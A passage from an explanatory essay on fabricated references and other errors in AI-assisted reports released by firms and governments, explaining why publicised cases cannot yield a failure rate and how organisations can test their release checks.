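A written policy on quality control clearly wasn't enough to prevent errors at PwC. The firm told the Financial Times that it expected all its people to follow its quality control processes, but didn't explain how the errors got through. South Africa withdrew its policy in April 2026, and the responsible minister promised consequences for the people in charge of "drafting and quality assurance", so someone apparently had the job of checking it.

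Outsiders exposed the errors in all of these cases, as in both Deloitte cases above. Internal review may still catch errors in other reports, but these successes rarely become news because a firm has no reason to announce that its reviewer deleted an invented reference before release.

The cases can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many sound documents organisations released or how many faulty ones remain undiscovered. For example, if organisations released 10,000 documents written with AI and outsiders exposed seven as faulty, the observed rate would be 0.07%. If outsiders noticed only one in 100 faulty documents, the true rate would be 7%. The South African and ENISA counts do give error rates, about 9% of sources and 5% of footnotes, but only within documents that became known because they were faulty.

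Public cases also overrepresent false references, because anyone can check a reference online. People outside a factory rarely see its work instructions, and a wrong torque value may go unnoticed until a bolt fails. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding AI mistakes, and it looks for the kinds its tools can detect.

The cases are more useful for finding weak points in a release procedure. Given Deloitte's experience, for example, a company could add an invented reference to a test report during final formatting and see whether anything stops its release.
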